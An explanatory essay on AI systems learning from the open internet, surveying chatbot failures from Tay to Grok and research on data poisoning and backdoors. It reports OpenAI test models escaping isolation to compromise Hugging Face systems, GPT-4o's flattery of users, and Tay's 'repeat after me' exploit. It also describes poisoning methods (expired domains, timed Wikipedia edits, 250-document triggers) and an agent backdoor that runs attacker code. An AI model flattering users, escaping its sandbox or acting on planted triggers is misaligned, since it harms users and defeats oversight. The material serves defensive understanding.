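# Should AI developers plan for worst-case misuse before letting systems learn from the open internet?

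## What does it mean for an AI system to learn from the open internet?

AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants learn most of what they know from the open internet, which consists of web pages, posts and conversations that anyone can write or alter without the developer's approval. Strangers can therefore influence what a system learns, and people in the field disagree about what developers must do about this. Some think developers must work out the worst misuse before the learning starts. Others think this is overcautious because some misuse is only discovered in real use. They prefer iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a system in steps and improves the safeguards along the way.

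OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training. According to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026), former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told *Fortune* that separating AI data centres from the internet would be a huge overhead for a company acting alone, and that he could not tell whether the security benefits would justify it.

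### Training, and two meanings of "unsupervised"

A language model is a network of simple units that learns by adjusting numbers called weights. Each connection between two units has a weight, which sets how strongly one influences the other. The weights start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training adjusts them little by little. If "Paris" follows "the capital of France is" often enough in the training text, the weights shift until the model produces "Paris" as the likely continuation.

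Developers train language models in stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates these stages with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. The first stage, pretraining, uses by far the most text, which is raw, low-quality material from the internet. The model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a stretch of text, and the training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next one more likely. Given "the cat sat on the", for example, the model learns to favour "mat".

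A pretrained model that receives a question may simply continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers. People write examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers adjust the assistant's weights to make it more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly.

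Writers often describe learning from the web as "unsupervised", a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the technical sense, unsupervised learning is learning from data that nobody has labelled. Pretraining fits this definition, though "self-supervised" is more exact, because the system learns to predict the next word and the correct answer is already in the text. In the everyday sense, "unsupervised" means that no person checks what the system takes in.

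A model that learns without labels from a library of hand-picked books is unsupervised in the technical sense, even though a person vetted its data. A model that learns from anonymous users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has plenty of labels, but perhaps nobody checks who supplied them. The dispute over the open internet concerns the everyday sense of "unsupervised", which is about whether anyone checks what the model learns from. The two senses are linked in practice because learning without labels lets developers use more text than anyone could read.

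### Five learning routes

A learning route is any way outside material changes a system's later behaviour. Routes differ considerably in speed and in how easily a developer can reverse a mistake.

| Learning route | Who can write into it | When the effect appears | What check sits in between | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawls for pretraining | Anyone who can publish or edit a public page | When a model trained on that crawl comes out | Filtering of the data, then tests of the finished model | With difficulty: retraining is costly and cheaper methods are approximate |
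| User conversations and ratings | Any user whose data the developer keeps for training | After the next round of post-training | Selection of the data, then tests before release | Yes, by returning to an older model or retraining without the bad data |
| Weight updates after release | Any user of the live product | Within hours | Mostly automated tests of each new version | Yes, by returning to an earlier version, at the loss of good updates made since |
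| Stored memory and retrieved pages | The user, and the author of any page or file the system fetches | In the next answer that draws on the material | Often no person; at most a filter or a stored index | Yes, by deleting the entry or blocking the page |
| Trial and error with web tools | Owners of the sites the model visits, and anyone who can post there | During training, and for the public at release | The scoring rule, monitoring and a closed test environment | The weights, yes; actions on other people's sites, often not |

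Large models work best with large datasets, so developers commonly scrape a wide range of public sources. Vassilev and colleagues note that this makes the models more vulnerable to data poisoning, in which people plant material in training data to change what a model learns. For example, someone might publish hundreds of pages praising a worthless medicine in the hope that a future chatbot will recommend it.

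*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides a poisoning attack into four stages. The attacker first finds a way into the data collection, such as through web scraping or an outside data supplier. The attacker then crafts samples that blend in with honest ones, training on the mixture skews the model, and the finished product ships with the fault. Such attacks are hard to stop mainly because the datasets are so big and varied that inspecting every sample is impractical. Vassilev, of NIST, says that poisoning only about 0.001% of the data can cause failures.

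Some poisoned data plants a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, called the trigger, appears. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs for everyone except the staff of one company, with the company's name in a file as the trigger. Attackers pick triggers that are rare in normal use, so ordinary testing is unlikely to find them. Zhao and colleagues point out that large networks make this easier because they can memorise a few odd samples without getting noticeably worse at anything else. Researchers measure these attacks by their attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the trigger produces the planted behaviour. The rate may be calculated for single attempts or as the chance of at least one success over several attempts, which gives higher numbers.

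Telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't immediately change its weights. According to Transformer, developers use human feedback to adjust the weights in large batches before release, and then freeze them. A conversation or rating can still affect the weights later if the developer keeps it and includes it in a further round of post-training. That delay gives someone time to sort the material first.

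Developers have good reason to want to choose which feedback a model learns from. A model that updated on all of it would be easy to turn racist, according to Transformer, and Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to post abusive messages. Even well-meaning users would probably make a model forget much of its original training after enough updates, because new training tends to overwrite old.

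Continual learning means updating a model's weights from new experience after its release. Developers usually assemble a fixed dataset, train a model on it, test the model and only then deploy it, according to an IBM explainer. Continual learning replaces the fixed dataset with a stream of new data.

Some commercial models continue to learn between major releases. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer on real users' interactions because it finds users harder to simulate than computers. It can produce a new checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, every five hours. For Tab, its model for suggesting the next piece of code, Cursor reported that it took at most two hours to release a new checkpoint and collect users' reactions for further training. The new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept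 rate.

At that pace nobody can read all the interactions before they affect the model. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, a secondhand account, reports that Cursor deploys a Composer checkpoint only if it passes quality checks, which test the model's behaviour but don't inspect what users put in. A developer who discovers damage afterwards can return to an earlier version. A hostile user would have to accept and reject enough suggestions dishonestly to shift the overall feedback, which is a fair obstacle, though its difficulty depends on how many accounts one person can open.

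A model may also change its own weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a preprint, posted in November 2026 by researchers from six US universities, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them with training tools switched off. The best edit raised its accuracy on maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model had no internet access, so outsiders could not add anything to the process. The result covers one model family and has not been independently replicated. The researchers nonetheless ask that a person approve every model made this way.

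An AI system can use new information without any change to its weights. When a chatbot greets a returning user by name, the software has usually taken a note from a separate database and given it to the model along with the new message. Web search works similarly. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the text that the model reads before answering. If a user asks about a firm's cash flow, the system may fetch last quarter's results and answer from them, even though the model was not trained on those figures.

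News reports use "learning" both for training a system on material and for letting it retrieve material from a database or web page. In both cases the system behaves differently because of something it encountered, but the difference matters when judging risk. Retrieved material affects only the answers that draw on it, and its influence ends once the system stops retrieving it. Training spreads what the system absorbs across the network's weights, so developers can't remove it by deleting an entry.

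Retrieval has a separate weakness because models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Someone who controls a page can hide a command in it, such as an order to forward the user's address book, and a model that fetches the page may carry it out. Vassilev and colleagues class this as indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data, and the attack can work as soon as a model reads the page.

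A developer can delay a system's exposure to new web pages by having it read stored copies. Search Engine Roundtable, a news site about web search, quotes an OpenAI help page on a setting for some ChatGPT workspaces that makes the system answer from indexed and cached pages instead of searching the live web. The delay applies to good and bad material alike. Pages the model retrieves can also affect its later training. If a developer trains on conversations in which the model read a poisoned page, the page's influence may extend beyond those conversations and into the model's weights.

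An AI system can learn from the open internet by trial and error. Developers train an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, by giving it a browser and a goal. The agent tries a sequence of actions, a scoring rule rates the result, and training makes the successful actions more likely next time. A model learning to find the cheapest flight will therefore pick up whatever habits work on the sites it visits. If clicking through every warning works on one of those sites, the model may learn to click through warnings.

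A model that learns by using the internet both reads and acts, so developers put it in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what it can reach. A stricter option is a cached web, a stored copy of pages that the model can browse without touching live sites. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said models can still learn to browse, search and use applications in its version. Strangers cannot add to the copy after the developer makes it, but it still contains whatever they had already written on those pages.

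### Harm going in and harm coming out

Internet access raises two different worries. Outsiders may corrupt the system by poisoning the web data or manipulating the ratings it learns from, or the system may harm outsiders by attacking or overloading their machines. The second can happen without outsiders planting anything, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

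Inward and outward harm need different remedies, because filtering a dataset won't stop an agent from breaking into a server, and even a perfect sandbox won't remove false claims from the training text. Outward harm is a particular concern during training because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes, models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. The two kinds of harm can also combine, as when a hidden command on a web page hijacks an agent and directs it against a third party, so a developer who prepares for only one will miss part of the problem.

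### The strongest attacker and the worst outcome

"Worst case" is also ambiguous. It can mean the strongest plausible attacker or the worst imaginable result, and these vary independently. An anonymous prankster who alters a drug dose on a public wiki is a weak attacker, yet a patient could die after following advice from a chatbot that repeats the altered dose. A company that spends millions on fake reviews so that shopping assistants favour its toasters is a strong attacker with a trivial aim. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two in their definition of risk, which combines how much an event threatens a system with how severe the outcome would be if it occurred.

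A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, what they can reach and what they want. One for a financial chatbot might describe a fraudster who can edit public web pages but has no access to the developer's machines, and who wants the chatbot to recommend a fake investment. Developers can test a threat model by red teaming, which means having people or models attack the system to find its faults before others do. A tester could play the fraudster, plant a harmless false claim on a test page and see whether the chatbot repeats it. Red teaming is also meant to find faults that the threat model left out.

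A developer who starts from possible attackers can list their abilities, such as editing a page or opening a thousand accounts, and have a tester try each one. There is no obvious place to stop when starting from harmful outcomes, because almost any system can be imagined contributing to a disaster. Worst-case misuse, as a standard for developers, combines the two approaches. It means the most harmful use that a capable and motivated outsider could plausibly make of a system or its learning route. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as plausible. Vassilev and colleagues decline to say how much risk is acceptable, arguing that the answer depends too much on the application.

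## What happened when chatbots learned from the public?

The best-known case of outsiders corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew after about 16 hours. Users had dictated many of Tay's worst posts to it, so the usual account, that it learned racism from its users, is partly doubtful. Later chatbots failed in other ways, and some had learned nothing from the people talking to them at the time.

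### Tay

Tay wrote in the style of a young American woman, and Microsoft aimed it at people aged 18 to 24. Its developers built it from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. Microsoft promised that Tay would improve with use, and Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that it would get smarter as more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its replies to each person. General improvement lets a hostile user affect everyone's conversations, whereas tailoring limits him to spoiling his own.

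Within hours, someone on the anonymous message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Users discovered that Tay would repeat anything if they first told it "repeat after me". A 2019 *IEEE Spectrum* article describes the campaign and is reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures.

Davi Ottenheimer, a security blogger, describes the exchange in *Repeat After Me* (2016). A user typed "repeat after me", and Tay replied that it would do its best. The user then typed something offensive, which Tay posted. The user took a screenshot of only that last message, so the dictated sentence looked like Tay's own opinion.

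Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft suspended the account. One of them, which Fortune (2016) quoted the next day, blamed George W. Bush for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and praised Hitler. Microsoft staff deleted many of the offensive tweets while Tay was still running, and some Twitter users used the hashtag #JusticeForTay to protest against the editing.

A Microsoft spokesperson first told eWeek that some users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, gave a fuller account two days after the launch in a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the team had built a lot of filtering into Tay, run extensive studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested the system. The team had prepared for many types of abuse, he said, but had made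 "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Lee took responsibility for not foreseeing it, but argued that developers have to test such systems in public.

He did not say what the oversight was, but he said the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience. That sounds more like a test of ordinary conversation than of an organised attempt to embarrass Microsoft. A bot can pass thousands of tests of ordinary conversation without anyone trying the one command that such an attempt would exploit.

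Tay gave safe, prepared answers about Eric Garner, a man whom New York police killed in 2014, and near-identical replies about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. Yet Tay apparently had no automatic filter on slurs, according to Fortune. Both could be true if Microsoft filtered mainly by topic, because a topic filter would have let through a dictated sentence that contained a slur but didn't mention Garner or Gamergate.

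Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March during testing. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay posted a tweet about smoking drugs in front of the police and then got stuck in a loop. It tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. The loop needed no hostile users, because Tay was replying to itself. The messages filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers until Microsoft shut it down again.

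### Did Tay learn, or only repeat?

Ottenheimer argues that learning had almost nothing to do with Tay's failure. He writes that he looked through tens of thousands of tweets and found that users had dictated almost all the offensive ones with the repeat command. He calls this command a backdoor, although it was a feature that Microsoft shipped and left open to everyone, not something planted in training data. Walker (2016), in *Reason*, also blames a poorly conceived piece of programming, but points out that Tay's developers had designed it to learn from its interactions as well.

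Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, tried to find out where the command came from. In *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he compared Tay with ALICE, an older free chatbot that works from hand-written rules. One of ALICE's rules makes it echo whatever follows the words "repeat this". Thomas inferred that Microsoft had reused ALICE or something like it and failed to remove an old rule. He also warned that other leftover rules might have been open to the same abuse.

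His evidence is suggestive but weaker than his title implies. He worked from outside Microsoft, and the match between Tay and ALICE is imperfect. When he typed "repeat after me" into the standard version of ALICE, it answered with three dots instead of echoing him. Tay did echo people who used that phrase, so if Microsoft did start from ALICE, someone must have changed the rule or used a different version.

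*The Verge*, in a report that is also in the AI Incident Database, concluded that in many of the nastiest tweets Tay was repeating what users had told it to say, but that some of the stranger ones were not copied this way. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. When another asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

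The Gervais reply does not prove that Tay absorbed language from the trolls, although the *IEEE Spectrum* article treats it as proof. Tay may have picked up the phrase from a hostile user earlier in the day, but it may equally have had it from the start, in the public data Microsoft used to build it. It may also have joined two unrelated fragments into a sentence nobody had ever written, which is how the reply reads. Comparing Tay's answers to the same questions before and after the 4chan campaign, or searching its logs for the phrase, would help distinguish these explanations, but Microsoft has published neither kind of evidence.

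Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, doubts that what Tay did should be called learning. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), he describes Tay as a statistical process that recorded users' words, cut them up and reassembled them. If he is right, Tay was closer to a system that retrieves stored text than to one whose weights change, and Microsoft could have repaired it by deleting entries from a database.

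Hammond lists several fixes that others had proposed. Microsoft could have given Tay a list of words to avoid, stopped it from learning from any single user, kept newly learned material out of its public posts or had a person moderate it. Hammond himself preferred a bot that could recognise when someone was toying with it. Only some of these fixes would have helped against users who dictated posts with the repeat command. A word list would have blocked the crudest requests, but a limit on learning from one user would not have helped, because the command worked without learning.

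The simpler explanation still prevailed. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a peer-reviewed study of how users saw Tay's personality and actions, introduces Tay as a bot that learned from Twitter users and had to be shut down for obscene tweets. That description matches what Microsoft had advertised, but the public evidence supports only that users dictated many of the worst tweets, probably most of them, and that learning from users may have contributed to the rest.

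### XiaoIce and Zo

Microsoft had some reason to expect Tay to work. Its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce had been running since May 2014, and Lee wrote that about 40 million people were using it. After Tay's collapse, some reporters called XiaoIce the "nicer" or "kinder" of the two, according to Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*.

XiaoIce learned from the public on a much larger scale than Tay. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how Microsoft's developers stored each user message with the reply to it. When a new message arrived, the software retrieved up to 400 possible replies from this store and ranked them. By May 2018 the developers had collected more than 30 billion pairs, and XiaoIce took 70% of its replies from its own past conversations.

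The software filtered conversations before storing them. For each pair of message and reply, it worked out features such as the topic, the emotion and the user's profile, and kept only replies that suited XiaoIce's persona, a cheerful, sympathetic 18-year-old girl. It also removed personal details and inappropriate content. The developers wrote fallback replies by hand to keep XiaoIce from saying anything offensive. Even so, Zhou and colleagues concede that they could not make XiaoIce fully predictable, since even a plain "yes" can be offensive if it answers the wrong question.

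XiaoIce is good evidence that a chatbot can reuse the public's words for years without failing as Tay did, but weaker evidence that the filter was the reason. Zhou and colleagues were describing their own product as it stood four years after launch. Many of XiaoIce's conversations were also private, so a user who coaxed an insult out of it had no audience, while Tay answered in public, where a single bad reply could reach thousands of people.

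Chinese censorship also makes the comparison harder. In 2017 Tencent removed XiaoIce from its messaging service QQ after screenshots circulated of the bot saying that its "China dream" was to go to America. Reuters later found that XiaoIce sidestepped politically sensitive questions. XiaoIce's record therefore looks clean only if one ignores the kind of reply that got it removed from QQ.

Microsoft replaced Tay with Zo in December 2016, launching it first on the messaging app Kik, which was much less public than Twitter. It programmed Zo to avoid politics and religion, but the block sometimes failed. In July 2017, during a conversation about healthcare, Zo told a BuzzFeed reporter that the Quran was "very violent". Microsoft said that such replies were rare and that it had acted to eliminate them.

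Zo's filter also caused problems when it worked as intended. In 2018 Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin reported in *Quartz* that Zo refused to discuss the Middle East, the Quran or the Torah, whether the user's comment was hostile, neutral or friendly, but would talk about Christianity. The filter made Zo less likely to embarrass Microsoft, but it also meant that Muslim users could not discuss their religion with the bot as Christian users could. Microsoft closed Zo down in stages during 2019.

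### Lee Luda

The South Korean company Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. About 750,000 people used it in three weeks. Scatter Lab also ran apps that analysed people's private messages, including one that estimated how much a romantic partner liked the user. It trained Luda on the messages that customers had uploaded to those apps.

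South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated and published its findings in April 2021. Scatter Lab had trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people, without removing or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. For the live service, it built a store of about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. Luda answered by choosing a sentence from that store, so its users were reading what real women had written to friends and partners.

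Scatter Lab said it had spent six months testing Luda and had added filters for offensive language and personal details. Luda still made hateful remarks about lesbians, disabled people and Black people, and users noticed what looked like real names and addresses in its replies. During the same weeks, members of some online forums traded tips on how to draw Luda into sexual conversations. This abuse does not explain the hateful remarks. Scatter Lab had assembled Luda's store of old messages before the launch, and the prejudice was most likely already in them.

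Scatter Lab withdrew Luda in January 2021 and promised to destroy the stored messages and the model. The commission imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $93,000 at the time). It ruled that customers who accepted a privacy policy mentioning the "development of new services" had not agreed to let their messages be used to build a chatbot. Scatter Lab relaunched Luda in 2022 with machine-generated replies instead of customers' sentences. A better hate-speech filter would have dealt with the remarks about lesbians, but it would not have fixed the lack of consent.

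### BlenderBot 3

Meta released BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. The bot searched the web for material to use in its answers and kept a memory of each conversation. Users could mark replies as good or bad, and Meta could use their conversations in later training if they agreed. In its announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta said it had developed ways to learn from helpful users while ignoring people who tried to teach the bot something harmful. It had also added safety filters and warned users that the bot might say untrue or offensive things.

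Within days of BlenderBot 3's release, reporters and other users published conversations in which it repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories, claimed that Donald Trump was still president and called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, creepy. Meta was saving user feedback for later rounds of training, so users could not have changed the model's weights in a weekend. The remarks more likely came from the text it had learned from before release and the pages it found while searching. Some accounts nevertheless treated the episode as a repeat of Tay.

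Meta kept the bot online. Joelle Pineau, who led its fundamental AI research, published early figures a few days after the launch. Users had given feedback on 260,000 of the bot's messages, flagging 0.11% (roughly 290) as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic. But the rate of inappropriate messages depends on who bothers to flag them, and a person who coaxes a bot into a conspiracy theory may be pleased with the result and flag nothing.

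### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered them. Users posted examples of it praising plainly bad ideas. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The model learned from the public during post-training, when OpenAI combines several reward signals to score a model's answers. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal pushed the model towards agreement. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Even if every user rated honestly, their combined ratings could still reward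 flattery.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts talk to the model and gave the update to a small share of users to see whether they liked it. The automated tests looked good and the trial users approved, but some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have supported their impression, and it released the update because of the favourable numbers. It later called this the wrong decision.

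The trial with users was a poor check on this fault because people who reward flattery with a thumbs-up will probably also like a flattering model in a trial. The same preference that caused the problem therefore helped the update pass. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's written instructions on 27 April to soften its behaviour, and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. It said it would add tests for flattery and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when the numbers looked good.

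### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. X users can bring Grok into a public discussion by tagging its account. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames.

In an apology on X four days later, xAI blamed the fault on a change to the software around the language model, not on the model itself. Outdated code had added old instructions to the text that Grok read before answering. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. When a thread contained extremist posts, Grok matched their tone and language. The instructions were active for 16 hours, about as long as Tay had been online.

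Grok therefore learned from the public through the material it retrieved for each answer. The values set out in its other instructions and training should have been the safeguard, but xAI said the outdated code caused Grok to ignore them. The company switched off Grok's written replies on X, removed the outdated code and published the new instructions. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate.

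No outsider has been able to check xAI's explanation in full, but it fits how quickly Grok failed and was fixed. If training on the posts had caused the failure, deleting a few lines of text would not have fixed it. But the explanation leaves out that an instruction to match an extremist's tone only works on a model that has already learned to imitate extremist writing, as Grok presumably had during training.

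### GPT-4chan

GPT-4chan differed from these cases because its developer deliberately made a toxic model. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, took GPT-J, a freely available language model, and trained it further on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, taken from a published research dataset of about 134.5 million posts. He then connected the model to bots that posted more than 15,000 messages on the same board in a day, without any notice that a machine had written them.

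Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download. The platform first restricted access and then blocked downloads, and several hundred academics and AI practitioners signed a letter condemning his actions. The critics objected mainly to the deployment rather than the training, since researchers who study hate speech train models on such material in closed settings. Kilcher replied that the posts were no worse than what the board's readers saw every day.

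He also reported that GPT-4chan scored higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions on which many people hold false beliefs. The score is weak evidence of honesty, because a model can do well on the test by being contrary. A developer who relied on the score alone would have judged GPT-4chan an improvement.

### Attacks, ordinary use and faults without learning

Sorting these cases requires asking whether anyone was trying to cause the failure and, separately, whether material from the public had changed the system in a lasting way. News coverage often merges these questions.

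| Case | Who or what set off the failure | Had the public's material changed the system before it failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Tay | A coordinated group of hostile users | For dictated tweets, no; for the others, nobody outside Microsoft knows |
| Zo | A reporter's ordinary questions | Unclear |
| Lee Luda | Ordinary and abusive conversations alike | Yes, through private messages collected by other apps |
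| BlenderBot 3 | Curious users and reporters testing its limits | Not through the feedback given after release |
| GPT-4o | Honest ratings from ordinary users | Yes, in its weights |
| Grok | xAI's instructions, together with extremist posts | No, the posts affected only the replies that drew on them |
| GPT-4chan | Its developer's own choice | Yes, by design |

Tay is the only clear attack on the list. Some users baited Grok, but xAI had told it to match their tone, and the people who harassed Luda did not write the sentences it answered with. The GPT-4o update is the clearest failure from ordinary use. A threat model limited to hostile outsiders would not have covered it, because satisfied customers pushed the model off course.

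Stricter control over training data would not have prevented several of these faults, because they did not come from learning. If Microsoft had trained Tay only on vetted books, the repeat command would still have worked and Tay would still have got stuck in a loop on its return. A software change caused Grok's worst day. Scatter Lab breached privacy when it took the messages without proper consent, regardless of what the model later learned from them.

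GPT-4o is therefore the only case here in which the developer itself traced a failure to what the public had taught a model after release. This doesn't mean such failures are rare, because all of these cases became famous through bad output that was easy to see and screenshot. A backdoor that responds only to a rare trigger produces no visible bad output until someone activates it.

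## How much bad data does it take to change a model?

Researchers study hidden backdoors by planting them in their own models. In 2025 experiments, about 250 bad documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish when given a trigger. More harmful behaviour has taken far more bad data, and one backdoor meant to bypass a model's safety training didn't last.

Most of the evidence comes from four studies published between 2023 and 2026. They measure bad data either as a percentage of the training text or as a number of documents. The choice matters because training sets keep growing, so a fixed percentage means more and more documents rather than a constant number such as 250.

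### Could an outsider reach the data at all?

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the training data, and studied the resulting damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker could actually do this. They considered an attacker who had little money or skill, had no inside knowledge, and could change only what a small number of web addresses displayed.

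Carlini and colleagues began with datasets for image models. Because of storage, copyright and privacy concerns, compilers of these datasets often publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on domains that have since expired, and anyone who buys one of these domains can replace its images while the captions stay the same. The researchers calculated that $60 would have been enough to buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million images each. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

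To check whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets, logged the requests, and answered each with an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have affected. They then tested the possible harm on a private copy of LAION-400M. After they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, a model trained on it misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

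Wikipedia has a different weakness. Its editors revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train models on periodic snapshots, and a malicious edit that is live when the snapshot is made stays in that copy. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when a snapshot would reach a given article. They combined this with how quickly editors had reverted past vandalism, and estimated that well-timed edits could get into the snapshot's copies of 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

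The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expected account bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker below 6.5%. They also trained no language models, so their work does not show how much poisoned text such a model can be trained on without harm.

### Which effects survive post-training?

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining text survive post-training. The attacker in their study could add documents up to a fixed share of the pretraining data, but could not choose when they appeared in training and knew nothing about the model's design or post-training.

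The researchers trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In the main experiments, 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million, were poisoned. The researchers then post-trained every model on clean data for helpfulness and safety.

Zhang and colleagues tried to plant four behaviours, each in a separate set of models. For three of them, a trigger in the prompt was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat private text from its instructions or comply with a harmful request. The fourth was a general bias, for example in favour of one brand of printer or the claim that California is larger than Texas. It needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject.

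The gibberish backdoor survived post-training best. Its trigger still produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts, and without the trigger the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones. The biases and the backdoor for stealing prompts also survived. In models with more than a billion weights, the prompt-stealing backdoor extracted more text than a hand-written attack did from clean models.

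The backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably survive safety training. With the trigger present, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, though their answers often became incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models had too little training to learn such a complicated pattern. If so, a more capable model might learn it, and this result is only weak evidence that safety training removes such backdoors.

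The researchers repeated the experiment with less poisoned data only for the gibberish backdoor. The effect was still clear at 0.001% of the data, or one million tokens. That figure applies only to this backdoor, which was the easiest of the four behaviours to plant.

### The 250-document result

An attacker who needs 0.1% of a very large dataset has to write an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the amount an attacker needs has to grow with the dataset. The attacker they modeled could insert a fixed number of documents and wanted the model to behave normally whenever the trigger was absent.

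The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each version three times from different random starting points. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, which brought the total to 72 models.

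The planted behaviour was again to produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The effect was about the same on both models, even though the share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest.

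Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. This is consistent with the failure that Zhang and colleagues reported with harmful requests, because here the poisoned examples were in the safety training itself and did not have to survive it.

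Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive post-training, but they found that the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when the model continued training on clean text. Making a model produce gibberish is also a fairly mild attack with limited uses, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher might want chatbots to break down whenever they retrieve its pages.

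### A backdoor in an agent that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built command-line agents with a more dangerous backdoor. These agents turn a user's request into commands that the user's computer runs. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to issue a command to download and run a program from an address the attacker controlled. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again.

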